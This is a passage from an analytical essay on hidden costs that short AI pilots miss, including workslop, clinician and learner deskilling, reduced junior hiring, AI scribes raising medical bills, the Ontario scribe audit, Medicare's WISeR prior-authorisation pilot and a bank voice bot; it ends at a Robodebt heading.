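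Senders' admissions are more convincing, since people have little reason to make themselves look careless. In *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up based on the same survey, 53% admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality at least some of the time. One in ten said this described half or more of the AI work they sent.

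Niederhoffer and her co-authors blame workslop on overloaded staff and on managers who demand AI use without explaining what it is for. In the survey, 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. But a single survey can't show that vague orders cause workslop, because badly run firms may have more of both. The quota change at the Chinese medical-device company is better evidence that pressure leads people to use AI pointlessly, although the staff there mostly wasted their own time. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive, and the company sells help with the problems the article describes.

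Workslop takes up the recipient's time within days, so a 90-day pilot is long enough to detect it, but not if the pilot questions only the people who have the tool. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale*, 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went up to managers and 16% came down from them. A firm could ask people in other departments to time themselves on a random sample of documents, without telling them which senders had the tool.

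A slower version of the problem would be harder to catch. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes an argument by management professors Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport that errors in AI-written documents build up until staff stop trusting the company's own records, which they call "knowledge decay". This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a controlled study, and it would not appear in any department's budget.

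### Skills that fade

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without it in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

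The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI. A clinic that compared this with its days without AI over the same period would have reported that AI helped find adenomas in 29 more patients per thousand. Compared with the months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 31 fewer patients per thousand, although that difference could be chance. If using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, AI looked useful partly because it was compared with their reduced performance.

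But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate had been 37.5%, against 25.2% for the men, so some of it could be regression to the mean.

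Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
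|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did clearly worse without it afterwards. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during their roughly two years in the study, which could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI at one centre in Japan over three years and found that detection without AI didn't decline.

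Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI altogether. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary habit of relying on the system. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Overall, the evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill is weak.

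If the Polish effect is real, it appeared within three months, but few clinics could detect it in a 90-day pilot. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase to reliably detect a change of five percentage points. Each Polish clinic did about 200 in the three months before it started using AI. A clinic would also need to measure unaided work before and during the pilot. The harm would fall on patients whose adenomas the doctors missed, and the expense on whoever paid for their cancer treatment years later.

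### Skills that people never learn

For beginners, the larger risk of using AI is failing to learn a skill, since they have less skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

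Random assignment makes it likely that AI caused the lower scores. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to supervise AI. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. But the developers took the quiz right after about half an hour of work, so the experiment can't show whether they would still have been behind after a month on the job. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an old model. A better one might explain more clearly or make it easier to skip learning.

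A pilot could mistake this kind of loss for success. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 computing students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or a web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them two days later (39% against 52%). Some of the memory questions were about details of the submitted code, which people remember better if they wrote the code themselves.

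Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and a random half could use AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The paper also cites research on customer-support agents that is consistent with learning from AI, and a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

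How people use AI may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write the essay lost their advantage within a week, while those who used it as a tutor kept theirs. Among Shen and Tamkin's developers, the four who handed all the coding to AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose how to use AI in all of these studies, so those who delegated may already have been less interested in learning.

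If delegating does reduce learning, demands for a quick return could make the problem worse. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, so students could use the time they saved to read. A manager who counts minutes saved wants that time back. That favours handing everything to AI, which was the quickest approach among the developers Shen and Tamkin studied.

The longest-running data support the same conclusion, but less strongly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI reliance were associated with slower improvement, except among users who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers had to infer AI use from practice records, and programmers may turn to AI because they are improving slowly.

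A 90-day pilot could detect weaker learning if it had a comparison group and ended with a test without AI. A firm that measures only output would probably see a gain. The harm would appear later, when someone had to repair a system that nobody understood, and it might fall on another team or on the employee's next employer.

### Fewer juniors

Firms may also stop hiring beginners who would have learned the work. Stanford researchers found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, while employment among more experienced workers stayed flat, according to The Decoder. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The steady employment of experienced workers also makes it less likely that the cause was a general drop in demand for these jobs.

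But AI isn't the only possible cause. Interest rates were rising steeply in late 2022, and technology companies were starting to lay off staff they had hired during the pandemic. A firm that needs to save money often freezes hiring before it lays anyone off. A freeze alone would shrink this age group, because people hired at 24 soon turn 26 and nobody replaces them.

The Next Web reports that companies attributed nearly half of more than 95,000 technology job cuts in 2026 to AI, but analysts doubted that many of those companies had AI systems able to do the work. Blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to overhiring. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on employment at their firms. That is evidence against large job losses overall, but a firm could hire fewer juniors and more experienced staff without changing its total headcount. AI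 has probably reduced junior hiring in some jobs exposed to it, but it is unclear by how much.

The delayed harm would be a shortage of experts. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that if firms hire fewer junior developers and those they do hire learn less, there will be fewer senior developers to design systems and check AI's work. It calls this the "skill pipeline problem." The prediction rests mainly on reasoning, since too little time has passed to observe such a shortage.

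Preventing the shortage may not be profitable for any single firm. Suppose a firm loses $50,000 while training a junior, and her work is then worth $15,000 a year more than her pay to any employer in the industry. The firm breaks even if she stays for a little over three years after training. If AI takes over the simple tasks that used to cover part of her cost, the loss might rise to $80,000, and she would have to stay for more than five years. Many people leave sooner, and a competitor that trained nobody can hire her.

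The shortage of senior staff might never matter if AI becomes good enough to do their work too. Models have improved quickly, and a firm that expects this to continue has some reason not to train people for jobs that may disappear. If the firm is wrong, it will find out several years later, when experienced staff retire and replacements are scarce and expensive. By then the cost will appear in the recruitment budget, and few people will connect it with an AI tool.

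A 90-day pilot could not detect a shortage that takes years to develop. The return on investment calculation would even count the cause of the shortage, unfilled posts, as a benefit because they reduce payroll.

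## Who pays when AI medical scribes raise revenue?

An ambient scribe is an AI system that listens to a doctor and a patient talking and drafts the medical note for the doctor to edit and sign. Doctors like scribes because many of them would otherwise write notes in the evening. In the United States, a fuller note can also justify a larger bill, and a clinic working out its return on investment counts the extra revenue as a gain. That money comes from insurers, employers, taxpayers and patients, whose added costs the clinic's calculation leaves out.

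### How a conversation becomes a bill

American clinics bill most office visits at one of up to five levels, based on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Renewing a prescription for a patient with well-controlled diabetes is usually a level 3 visit. If the doctor also manages the patient's high blood pressure, it usually becomes level 4. A tired doctor may treat both conditions but write about only one, and the clinic should then bill level 3.

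Each level is worth a number of relative value units. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, uses these units to compare how much work and expense different services involve. The clinic receives:

payment = relative value units × dollars per unit

Medicare paid about $32 a unit in 2025. If the level 3 visit is worth 2.75 units and the level 4 visit 4 units, the clinic receives about $88 for the first and $128 for the second. A scribe that records the conversation about blood pressure therefore brings in an extra $40. Private insurers mostly use the same codes but negotiate their own prices.

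### What doctors and clinics gain

The best evidence for scribes is about how doctors feel. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review, describes a trial in which Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors' ratings of how demanding their work was, on a scale from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other. Doctors with scribes were also less exhausted. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among 263 clinicians after 30 days, but it had no comparison group, and novelty could explain part of the fall over such a short period.

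The time savings are smaller and less certain. The review's pooled estimate was a small reduction in documentation time, with a confidence interval from a large reduction to a moderate increase. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) cites a study of five American academic medical centres in which documentation took 16 minutes less per eight hours of patient care. Little of the saved time turns into extra appointments. *Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026) describes a Canadian programme in which about three-quarters of clinicians reported saving time, but only about a fifth of those used it to see or take on more patients.

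*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI scribes affected revenue at UCSF Health, the University of California San Francisco's health system. The study followed 1,565 doctors from January 2023 to April 2025, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. The health system didn't require adopters to see more patients. In a difference-in-differences comparison with the other doctors, adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units and had 0.80 more visits a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor.

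The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways the researchers couldn't observe. The two groups' billing had followed similar paths before adoption, which reduces this concern. The estimate for extra visits is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

Most of the gain probably came from the extra visits. Adopters billed only 0.04 more units per visit, so they would have needed about 45 visits a week for larger bills to explain all 1.81 units. Doctors averaged about ten, based on the study's records. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't rule out upcoding, which means billing for more complex care than the patient received. But if extra visits explain most of the added revenue, most of the added spending bought patients more care.

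In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user a month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. A clinic that gained $3,044 a year would lose 15% to 49% of what it paid, so it might still want more revenue. This calculation leaves out the benefit of lower exhaustion unless the clinic can show that fewer doctors quit. Neprash expects some organisations to press doctors to see more patients to recover the cost.

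Other clinics report much larger gains. The Peterson Health Technology Institute found that one health system brought in $1,004 more per provider a month (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). If a licence costs $400 a month, the return is about 150%.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, argue that the business case for scribes has moved from saving doctors time to raising revenue. They cite a 2025 funding announcement by the scribe company Ambience Healthcare, which promoted its product's effect on "revenue-cycle performance". This fits the claim that AI tools are more likely to be adopted when their benefits can be counted. But doctors seem to want scribes anyway, since more than 10,000 Canadian clinicians signed up within two weeks for a free one-year licence.

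### The cost to everyone else

The largest estimate of what AI billing costs other people comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide "may be tied to" more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. Of this, $663 million is for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion is for outpatient care. The estimate covers three years, according to *Payer study* (2026) from HFMA, a professional association for hospital finance staff.

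*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes Blue Health Intelligence's analysis of hospital stays. Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed amount per admission, and more if the hospital records complications. The researchers compared what admissions cost in 2024–25 with what they would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its 2022–23 level. They found that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and attributed about a fifth of the rise to coding. But this method also counts any real increase in illness as coding. The brief covers only inpatient claims, so it doesn't explain the outpatient estimate, which is more than 70% of the $2.3 billion.

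The researchers looked at anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. They compared the hospitals where the diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with the others.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals, anaemia on the bill | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
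| Other hospitals, anaemia on the bill | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others. The first half of their rise could therefore be catching up after years of missing the diagnosis, but they then rose well past the others. Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that many patients with this anaemia need only iron or monitoring, so the diagnosis can be right without a transfusion.

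An audit of patients' charts is harder to dismiss. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with this diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer's own obstetrician reviewed cases there and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. The insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

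Wennberg and colleagues didn't know which hospitals used AI. They infer its role because the rise coincided with hospitals' adoption of scribes and coding software. They also cite earlier research showing that hospitals were already recording more complications between 2012 and 2019, before these tools were common. AI may have sped this up, but the $2.3 billion doesn't measure its effect. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that by September 2026 the association had published another estimate, of about $942 million over two years.

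Insurers pay these bills first, but they can pass the cost on. In the private market, Dai and colleagues expect employers and workers to pay through higher premiums until insurers cut their payments. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expected employers' medical costs to rise by 9% in 2027, with AI documentation among the largest causes. Fortune (2026) reports that AI was the top new pressure on costs in PwC's report, but not the biggest cause of the rise overall.

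Patients can also pay directly. Neprash gives the example of a scribe helping to turn a routine preventive visit into a visit about a medical problem, which leaves the patient with an unexpected bill.

### Upcoding or earlier undercoding?

Hospitals and insurers largely agree that scribes raise the level of billing. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all admitted this in private. Hospitals and insurers disagree about whether the higher bills are correct.

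Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of their visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones.

The analysis has no comparison group, and much of the rise may have other causes. Most of the growth in scribe use came near the end of the period. New rules in 2021 also changed how doctors choose a billing level, giving less weight to the patient's history and physical examination. An earlier Trilliant analysis of physicians' offices in general found that the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That increase is almost as large as the smallest one among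 the six systems.

Trilliant's analysts think doctors used to undercode, partly because of incomplete notes and partly for fear of being accused of fraud. They consider fraud an unlikely explanation for the higher bills because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But if a scribe tends to record passing remarks as medical problems, it will inflate bills at every clinic that uses it, without any doctor intending it.

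The hospitals' reply, in the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is that AI makes coding more accurate, patients are older and sicker, and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. The association cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. This is weak support, because the index comes from the same billing codes that insurers are disputing.

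Each party would gain if others accepted its explanation.

| Party | Explanation | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Hospitals and clinics bill for complexity that isn't there | A reason to pay less for high-level visits |
| Hospitals and clinics | Notes are more accurate and patients are sicker | They keep the extra revenue |
| Companies that sell the software | AI corrects years of incomplete notes | They can advertise higher revenue without suggesting fraud |

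Some insurers earn more when a scribe finds more diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a set amount for each member, and pays more for members with more diagnoses. The hospital association cites an official advisory commission's 2025 estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.

Billing data alone can't show whether a scribe is recording work that doctors used to leave out of their notes or overstating what they did. Suppose two clinics each see a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, and each used to bill level 3. At one clinic, the doctor had always managed both conditions but wrote about only the diabetes, and the scribe now records both. At the other, the doctor asks about blood pressure in passing, and the scribe writes it up as a condition the doctor managed. Both clinics now submit identical claims, at level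 4 with the same two diagnoses, and each counts the same $40 towards its return.

Even assigning scribes at random could show only that they raise bills, not whether the old or the new bills were right. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the notes with the conversations. Trilliant's analysts point out that scribes create a digital record that makes this possible, and Dai and colleagues propose random audits that check signed notes against the audio.

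Insurers have mostly chosen a cheaper response. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 visits one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. Advisory Board puts the average difference at about $50 a visit. The hospital association complains that insurers often do this without reading the notes and often reverse the decision if the hospital appeals.

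In the example above, automatic downcoding would correct the second clinic's bill but underpay the first. It would also underpay a clinic that had always written complete notes without a scribe, so that clinic would bear some of the cost of other clinics' scribes. If insurers cut their basic rates instead, Dai and colleagues expect late adopters to lose out in the same way. The UCSF study ended six months before Cigna's change, so its finding that denials didn't rise may no longer hold.

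### Errors in the notes

Insurers have a financial reason to look for inflated bills, but nobody has as strong a reason to look for a wrong drug name in a note, which could do a patient far more harm. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved scribes that doctors can buy. The agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the scribes' notes. All 20 approved vendors' scribes made mistakes.

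| Mistake in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Made something up, such as a referral or a blood test | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

One invented statement was that the doctor had found no masses, although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. If a real note contained that sentence, the next doctor to read it might see no need to check, and the error would then go unnoticed until the patient had symptoms.

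Two recordings are too few to estimate how often scribes make mistakes in practice. The auditors also didn't report how doctors' own notes on the same consultations would have scored, and busy doctors leave things out too. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Alberta, told Glauser that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. He is very probably right about the models, so a scribe built on a current one should make fewer of these mistakes.

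The way Supply Ontario used the results is more troubling. It scored bidders out of 530 points and required at least 371 to get on the list.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30.0% | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 22.6% | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 17.5% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10.0% | 47 |
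| Format of the notes | 47 | 8.9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 3.8% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 1.9% | 6 |

The 93 points for security consisted of 63 for the vendor's own controls, 20 for an outside audit report and 10 for assessments of threats and privacy risks. No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder could score zero on accuracy, bias and security and still get 407 points, well above the 371 needed for approval. A bidder with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

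Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' advice to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. It argued that the scoring followed a stage with mandatory requirements, and that the two stages together gave these criteria enough weight. But in that stage vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements. Vendors also had to describe how they controlled bias, though they did not have to provide test results. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future.

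This scoring shows that measuring a hidden cost achieves little if the result barely affects the decision. It doesn't show that pressure to prove a return led the agency to neglect accuracy, because the largest share of the points went to local presence, which has little to do with either.

### Who checks the notes

Physicians responded to the audit by saying that nobody expects them to use a scribe's note without reading it. Li told Glauser that the doctor remains responsible for its accuracy, as with dictation. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, always reviews his notes and has caught his scribe writing that a patient from Iran came from Iraq and that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. This objection to the audit's test results is fair because the auditors reported errors in drafts, and careful review would remove many of them before they reached a patient's record.

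OntarioMD, which advises the province's doctors on technology, had issued guidelines telling them to check the notes, but the auditors found that the scribes had no feature requiring doctors to confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether future contracts could include such a feature.

Careful review would also use up much of the time that scribes save. If a doctor sees 20 patients in eight hours, a saving of 16 minutes is 48 seconds per patient. That figure presumably already accounts for the checking doctors do now, so one more minute of review per note would cancel it. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the doctor has to remember what the note leaves out. As scribes improve, doctors may reasonably check them less, which could let the remaining errors through.

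Doctors have some reason to be careful, because they can be sued. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, describes AI scribes' mistakes as hard to detect and says they could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. But a patient can only sue over an error that somebody has found. Compulsory sign-off might remind doctors to check for errors, although they can sign off without reading the note.

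## What happens when savings are counted and harm to the public is not?

Insurers that think AI scribes inflate medical bills can pay less for each visit or use AI to refuse payment altogether. An organisation that automates refusals sees the saving in its own accounts almost at once. If the system makes a mistake, the harm often falls on a patient, and the organisation has little reason to record it.

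Something similar can happen when a bank automates its phone lines or a government automates its debt collection. The three cases below all became public because of harm or a dispute, so they can't show how common the pattern is. An organisation would rarely make the news if it saved money without hurting anyone, or if its victims never found out.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing it in six states for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine for back pain. The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model and will run for six years. In each state, a private company reviews the requests, and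 CMS encourages it to use AI. Doctors can treat a patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

CMS argues that traditional Medicare pays doctors by the volume of services, which may encourage unnecessary treatment. The agency cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that supports the pilot, calls it a targeted test of human-checked reviews. The argument has some force, because an unnecessary injection costs money and carries risks, and a patient who avoids one gains a hidden benefit.

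The dispute is mainly about how CMS pays the companies. It pays the contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews. A WISeR company earns nothing for approving a request. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), each refusal that stands earns the company:

payment = average cost of the visit × (1 − existing refusal rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The existing refusal rate is the share of claims for the same service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it to avoid paying for savings that Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier depends on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. Suppose a visit costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the existing refusal rate is 4%.

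| Quality score | Quality multiplier | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 100% | 100% | $240 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $228 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $216 |

A company with 1,000 refusals would lose $24,000 if it fell from the best band to the worst. It could make up the loss with about 111 extra refusals, as long as nobody overturned them. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot for poor performance, which is a much stronger threat than the multiplier.

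CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several other protections for patients. The company cannot refuse a request until a licensed clinician has reviewed it. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician, and the company bears the cost of handling this. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, and none if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. In July 2026, the companies were also due to start exempting doctors who had at least 90% of their requests approved.

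These protections work best when somebody contests the refusal. Suppose a contested refusal costs the company $60 to handle, and doctors win whenever they contest a wrong one. The company would then profit from wrong refusals, which save it $240 each when uncontested, unless doctors contested more than 80% of them. This ignores the cost of the first review and the risk of an audit, so the real threshold would be lower.

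A formal appeal is also harder than a resubmission because the doctor must first treat the patient, submit the claim and have Medicare deny it. If the patient gives up and remains in pain, there is no claim to appeal, and CMS counts the refusal as a saving. The company also keeps its payment if a doctor resubmits the request more than 120 days after the refusal and gets it approved.

The formula measures savings fairly carefully. For example, CMS uses current prices, which matters because most of the spending on these services goes on skin substitutes for wounds. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that rising prices drove most of the growth in that spending. CMS brought in new national payment rates for skin substitutes at the same time as WISeR, so simply comparing spending before and after would wrongly credit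 WISeR with the effect of the new rates too. But the formula doesn't deduct the cost of any treatment a patient needs instead, or of the time doctors and patients lose.

Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to go home and return about a month later. The extra trip took five hours, and the delay presumably caused him some pain.

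### What the records show so far

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to decide within three days.

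CMS knew about many of the problems early. Hanson reports that it wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. Both companies blamed a rushed start. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't fully working or tested, and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was.

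Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals, where approvals took 15 to 20 days in April. Before the pilot, they took three days for routine care and one day for urgent care. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for spinal injections. Both Cantwell and the hospitals have reason to emphasize the delays, since she is a Democrat who opposes the pilot and hospitals lose revenue when Medicare refuses treatment. But CMS confirmed long delays in other states in its own letters.

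Approval rates vary considerably. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. The review therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed. The company in Texas has the same payment formula as Virtix, so the formula alone can't explain why Virtix refused more than half. Some refusals are also for technical errors in the paperwork, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how many treatments were unnecessary.

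Figures on appeals are harder to find. In June Representative DelBene's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress asking CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, waiting times and appeal rates. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals, those in Oklahoma and Texas referred its questions to CMS. CMS is the only body that could compare all six companies, and it also reports the savings.

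The best evidence on how treatment changed comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country using health records from 2024 to June 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted changes.

| Change in use | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
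| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

After adjusting for earlier trends, Neprash and Barnett found that the pilot reduced injections by 15% and the other services by about 20%. A before-and-after comparison would have missed half of the fall in injections. Services that CMS left out of the pilot did not change significantly, so prior authorisation probably caused the reductions. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

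The study can't separate the effect of AI from that of paperwork, which deters doctors no matter how the company reviews it. Neprash acknowledges that the study also doesn't show whether patients needed the treatment they didn't get. If most of the missing injections were useless, patients and taxpayers both gained, but if most were useful, the saving came partly from leaving pain untreated. Barnett suspects that doctors are adapting quickly, in which case the pilot could add work without much changing who gets care.

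The warning letters became public only because of EFF's lawsuit, though doctors, hospitals and journalists had been describing the delays for months. Hanson points out that the letters don't show that anyone lost treatment they needed. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal of the pilot. A temporary spending law keeps the pilot running until 11 December 2026, and Congress could use the next spending law to stop it.

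### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Even if this figure was right, it seems too small to explain the job cuts. Forty-five people working 35 hours a week provide 1,575 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each took about 47 minutes. The bank may have expected further reductions or counted other work that the bot took over.

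The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, said that calls were in fact rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff. It admitted that its initial assessment had not adequately accounted for all relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant. It offered the staff a choice of keeping their jobs, moving to other roles or leaving.

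The bank counted calls that no longer reached its staff, but that number doesn't show whether anyone solved the customers' problems. The bank would also have needed to count repeat calls, waiting times and overtime. Its phone and payroll systems presumably recorded most of this, and the team leaders answering phones could have told managers that something was wrong.

This is a weak example of harm to the public because there is little public evidence of how customers fared. The only people known to have suffered were the 45 staff, who spent about a month believing they had lost their jobs. They had a union with the means to challenge the bank's figure, which callers stuck with a bad bot don't have.

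### Robodebt

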